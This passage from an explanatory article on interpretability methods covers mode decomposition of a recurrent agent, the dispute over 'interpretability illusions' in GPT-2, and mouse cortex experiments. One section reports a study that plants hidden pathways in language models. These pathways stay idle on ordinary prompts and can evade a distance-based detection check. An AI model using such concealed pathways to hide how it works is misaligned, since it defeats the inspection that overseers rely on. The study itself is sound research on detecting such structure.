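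The loop is also only part of the mechanism. Hawes and Nolan decomposed the network's recurrent weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, which they call modes:

$$W_h = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each mode reads the hidden state along $v_k$ and pushes it along $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. The strengths of the first two modes averaged 5.2 times the mean strength of the rest, and their output directions closely matched the first two principal components. These modes therefore seem to generate most of the loop.

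With five modes, the agent collected more than 75% of rewards at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 modes to collect more than 99%. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 modes collected no uncued rewards.

To find out what the weaker modes do, Hawes and Nolan ran the agent at a constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. Activity in the first two modes then overshot or undershot the value for the agent's new location, depending on where the agent was. The full network corrected this error on the next step. When they cut the network down to its first two modes just before that step, the error remained.

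They then removed connections between modes. Removing the inputs from later modes to either of the first two quickly reduced uncued rewards to zero, while removing the inputs to later modes barely changed them. So the weaker modes correct the location estimate through many small contributions. These modes matter most at unfamiliar speeds, where the errors are larger.

The choice of performance measure affects how many modes seem sufficient. In a two-dimensional maze version of the task, the agent could collect the maximum reward with 64 modes, but it took less efficient routes and location decoding was still poor. Measuring only reward would have missed the contribution of the remaining modes.

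### Why loadings miss the influential units

A unit's loading on a component is its entry in that component's direction vector. In this network, looking for the most influential units among those with the largest loadings worked poorly.

To measure each unit's influence, Hawes and Nolan removed its input to the other recurrent units, one unit at a time, left its connections to the action layers intact and recorded how far the most likely stopping place moved. Units with similar loadings on the second component often had very different effects. Changing the activity of less than 2% of the units, selected by this measure, was enough to shift the stopping place predictably, while selecting units by their loadings required larger groups.

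A unit's loading on a principal component depends on how its activity varies, but its influence on the rest of the network also depends on its outgoing weights. Two units with identical activity have identical loadings, but if one has outgoing weights ten times as large, silencing it removes ten times as much input to the rest of the network.

### A pathway that is normally idle

Even an intervention that produces exactly the predicted behaviour can do so through the wrong pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when an experimenter takes the value along one direction from another run. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the changed state is

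$$h' = h + (v^\top h_{\text{other}} - v^\top h)\,v$$

In their toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so the network copies its input. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect it but is always zero. The table shows the effect of replacing values in a run with input 1 with those from a run with input 5.

| Direction replaced | New state | Output |
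|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Replacing the value along the combined direction of units 1 and 2 changes the output to 5, just as replacing unit 3 does. But in normal runs, the signal passes only through unit 3. Unit 1 differs between the runs, and replacing the value along the combined direction transfers part of that difference to unit 2, which is normally idle.

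Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which the first clause names two people, such as Mary and John, and the second has John giving something to an unnamed person. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They used optimization to find a direction that made the model act as if the two names had swapped places in the first clause. They searched in an MLP layer (a block of units) that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the main hidden state. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

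| What was replaced | MLP layer | Main hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that can't affect later computation or, for the main hidden state, can't affect three attention heads important to the task. Most of the effect in the MLP layer depended on that part, and replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer. The direction in the main hidden state passed both checks.

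### The dispute over illusions

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activity often varies in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part. In the toy network, Makelov and colleagues consider the direction of unit 3 faithful. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, an increase only 20% as large.

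The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect for the misleading direction, so it ranks the faithful direction as worse. But rescaling what is left of each direction to length 1 makes both recover the full effect, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden state. Removing the disconnected part therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

This objection is less damaging to the GPT-2 result. Replacing the whole MLP layer didn't produce the effect, and Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after substituting random matrices for the layer's weights. Since such a direction can appear without learned weights, finding one is poor evidence of a learned mechanism.

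Wu and colleagues also consider the language-model evidence weak, since the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Both groups agree that such directions are probably common and that a direction in the main hidden state can switch most answers. They disagree mainly about whether an effect through a normally inactive pathway reveals real structure in the network or misleads people about how it works.

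### Can distance from natural states reveal the wrong pathway?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so the models behaved normally. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

One test measured how well successful interventions that used a planted, wrong pathway could be identified by their distance from the nearest natural states. On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interventions that used the wrong pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than those that used the right one.

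A test further along in the network worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping later units within their ranges from natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal ranges. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

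Hawes and Nolan's check is therefore not conclusive, but it is more informative than checking the altered state alone because it follows the activity over time. Their use of PCA to choose directions is also reassuring. In Liu and Chen's experiments, an optimizer that searched for effective directions often found the planted pathways, which accounted for 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task when they pushed units out of range. PCA does not search for an effect on behaviour, so it has no comparable tendency to find idle pathways.

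It is less clear how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the optimizer from using the genuine direction. Their test would miss many cases of the problem in which each unit stays within its normal range.

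### Evidence without setting the state

Experimenters can rarely set the activity of a whole population of neurons in a brain to chosen values. Comparing trials that differ in only one respect is a partial substitute. In the 133 matched mouse trials of Voigts and colleagues, activity differed with the animal's history both before the second landmark appeared and 200 milliseconds afterwards. The animal's current view and movement were nearly the same, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

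This shows that the retrosplenial cortex carries information about the history, but not that the mouse uses it. Voigts and colleagues therefore tested whether activity before the second landmark predicted the mouse's mistakes. They used 11 sessions, with equal numbers of correct and wrong choices so that guessing would be right half the time. A classifier predicted the outcome better than chance from the spikes in the five seconds before the landmark appeared. The prediction failed in sessions where the mice performed poorly, which suggests that the relationship develops as they learn the task.

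Activity and errors could still have a common cause. Voigts and colleagues did not limit this analysis to matching paths, so the mice may have moved differently before a mistake. Activity in this region also reflects position and movement. Comparing the result with that of a classifier that receives only the path would show how much the neural activity adds to the prediction.

In 42 of 79 matched trials, the activity at the second landmark was close to that of trials with the other history. It then tended to move in the same direction as those neighbouring trials, as one would expect if a state in the wrong region led the mouse to mistake one landmark for the other.

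Finally, Voigts and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the retrosplenial cortex of four mice trained on a simpler task. The mice had trouble combining a remembered position with a landmark but could still go to a visible target, so the region is necessary for this kind of reasoning. Silencing all of it does not show which directions in its state space matter, however. Voigts and colleagues conclude that the region's dynamics are "consistent with, and sufficient for" the mechanism in their artificial network. "Sufficient" here means that the recorded activity has the properties the mechanism needs, not that a mouse has been shown to solve the task with only those patterns.
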